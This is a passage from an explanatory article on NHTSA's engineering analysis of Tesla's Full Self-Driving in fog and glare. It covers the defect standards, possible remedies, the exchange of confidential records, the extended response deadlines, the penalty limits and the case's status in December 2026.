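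NHTSA has a second way to establish a defect, which does not depend on counting failures. It writes that when the engineering cause is known, it need not analyse the performance record, and that a software defect then exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". This probably explains why so much of the July letter is about how the detection software works and what Tesla's engineers knew about its limits. If Tesla's own documents show that the system cannot recognise airborne dust, for example, the number of crashes NHTSA has found matters much less.

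However, the rule about software is NHTSA's own view, stated in guidance that the agency describes as non-binding. If Tesla refused a recall order, a court would consider the evidence afresh, and the government would have to prove its case.

The other requirement, unreasonable risk, concerns future harm. NHTSA normally has to expect a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, a very small number is sufficient, as an appeals court found in a case about carburetors that caused engine fires. A downward trend is not a defence in such cases, so Tesla could not rely only on evidence that cars with newer software crash less often. One pedestrian has already died, and drivers still use FSD in glare and fog, so this requirement looks easier for NHTSA to meet.

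The public evidence from nine crashes would be a weak basis for a contested recall, but the crashes are a good reason to demand the internal records that could support one.

### From reacting to warning

NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect, which affects what Tesla would have to fix. Under the 2024 version, the software has to respond to poor visibility, but under the 2026 version the driver does, and NHTSA is assessing whether the alert leaves "sufficient time to respond".

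A remedy for the 2024 version would have to change how the car drives. FSD might need to slow down in fog, not start in it, or stop safely if the driver did not take over. Sounding a chime while continuing at 65 mph would not be enough. That version also made it easier to argue that no camera-only car could react appropriately. If so, the remedy might involve new sensors or strict limits on where FSD operates.

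The 2026 version better fits a system with a supervising driver. In principle, Tesla could satisfy it with software that detects fog sooner and alerts the driver clearly. In practice, the problem may not be much easier to fix, because some alerts would still come too late unless the car also slowed down. If older computers can't run the improved detector, Tesla would have to replace them or restrict FSD in those cars.

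NHTSA has also broadened its questions while narrowing the alleged defect. In July it wrote that it would keep considering whether drivers get enough information to make timely decisions "at all times". It asked about Tesla's publicity, its driver monitoring and the kinds of misuse the company had anticipated. A recall could therefore cover more than the alert.

The letter also requires Tesla to state, for every change related to the alleged defect, whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons. This matters because a company that quietly fixes a safety defect with a software update has not met its duty to notify owners and NHTSA. Tesla must also give the reduction in crashes it expected from each change and the reduction it got. Those would be the most useful figures in the response, if Tesla has them.

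### Two years of requests and confidential replies

Most of what NHTSA has learned since 2024 is not public. The table gives the main exchanges.

| NHTSA's request | Subject | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | First formal request, on FSD in reduced visibility | First reply on December 18, 2024; Tesla asked for secrecy for the marked parts |
| May 2025, with a follow-up on July 1 | Tesla's planned robotaxis | Answer to the follow-up given at meetings around the end of July; Tesla claimed all of it as confidential |
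| December 2, 2025 | Data on 22 SGO incidents | By December 16; Tesla asked for secrecy for the marked parts |
| March 3, 2026 | Data on eight SGO incidents | By March 9; Tesla asked for secrecy for the marked parts |
| July 2, 2026 | 24 requests for the engineering analysis | Due August 12 and September 23; no answers public |

The robotaxi questions came shortly before Tesla launched its service in Austin, Texas. They don't quite fit the case as it now stands. A robotaxi without a supervising driver has nobody to warn, so its software has to handle fog or stop the car. The July letter covers only the "Beta" and "Supervised" versions of FSD, so the alleged defect doesn't include a driverless version.

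NHTSA's rules require a company that wants information kept confidential to submit a full version and a public version with the confidential parts removed. The agency's chief counsel then decides whether the claim is justified. In its December 2024 request, Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that protects information a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Tesla added that NHTSA has "a long history" of treating such material as confidential.

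Some of this is reasonable, because source code, thresholds and training data could help a competitor, and crash files contain personal details. But a competitor would probably gain little from knowing that an alert sounded one second before a particular crash. The senators complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports, and asked NHTSA why it allows this.

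### Deadlines and penalties

Tesla originally had until August 12, 2026 to answer all 24 requests. On August 5, the last day it could ask for more time, it requested a six-week extension for eight of them, to September 23, and NHTSA agreed the next day. The eight include the data on individual crashes, the material behind "Radar Saves Us", the tests of direct photon counting and the question about a recall. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material, which is plausible for a request that includes emails, meeting notes and drafts. The other 16 answers, including the mileage figures, were still due on August 12.

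A company that fails to answer fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. If NHTSA treated each of the 24 requests as a separate violation, the total would reach it in about seven months. These sums are small for Tesla, so the threat of a court order is probably the stronger incentive. Nothing public suggests that NHTSA has sought a penalty or a court order.

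### The status on December 5, 2026

The engineering analysis was still open on December 5, 2026, with no recall announced and no formal finding of a defect. NHTSA's latest public filing in the case is the August 6 memo that extended the deadlines. Both deadlines have passed without a public answer from Tesla, though the company may have replied in full and claimed confidentiality again.

NHTSA closed a separate investigation into braking in about 695,000 Teslas in July 2026, the same month it sent the 24 requests. But the visibility investigation was growing, with more vehicles, more crashes and more detailed questions than at the start.

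New crashes may still change this case. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. NHTSA has not publicly connected any of them to poor visibility or added them to this case. It also has not said what it found in the six recent incidents it set out to examine in March. NHTSA aims to finish the engineering analysis by mid-September 2027.
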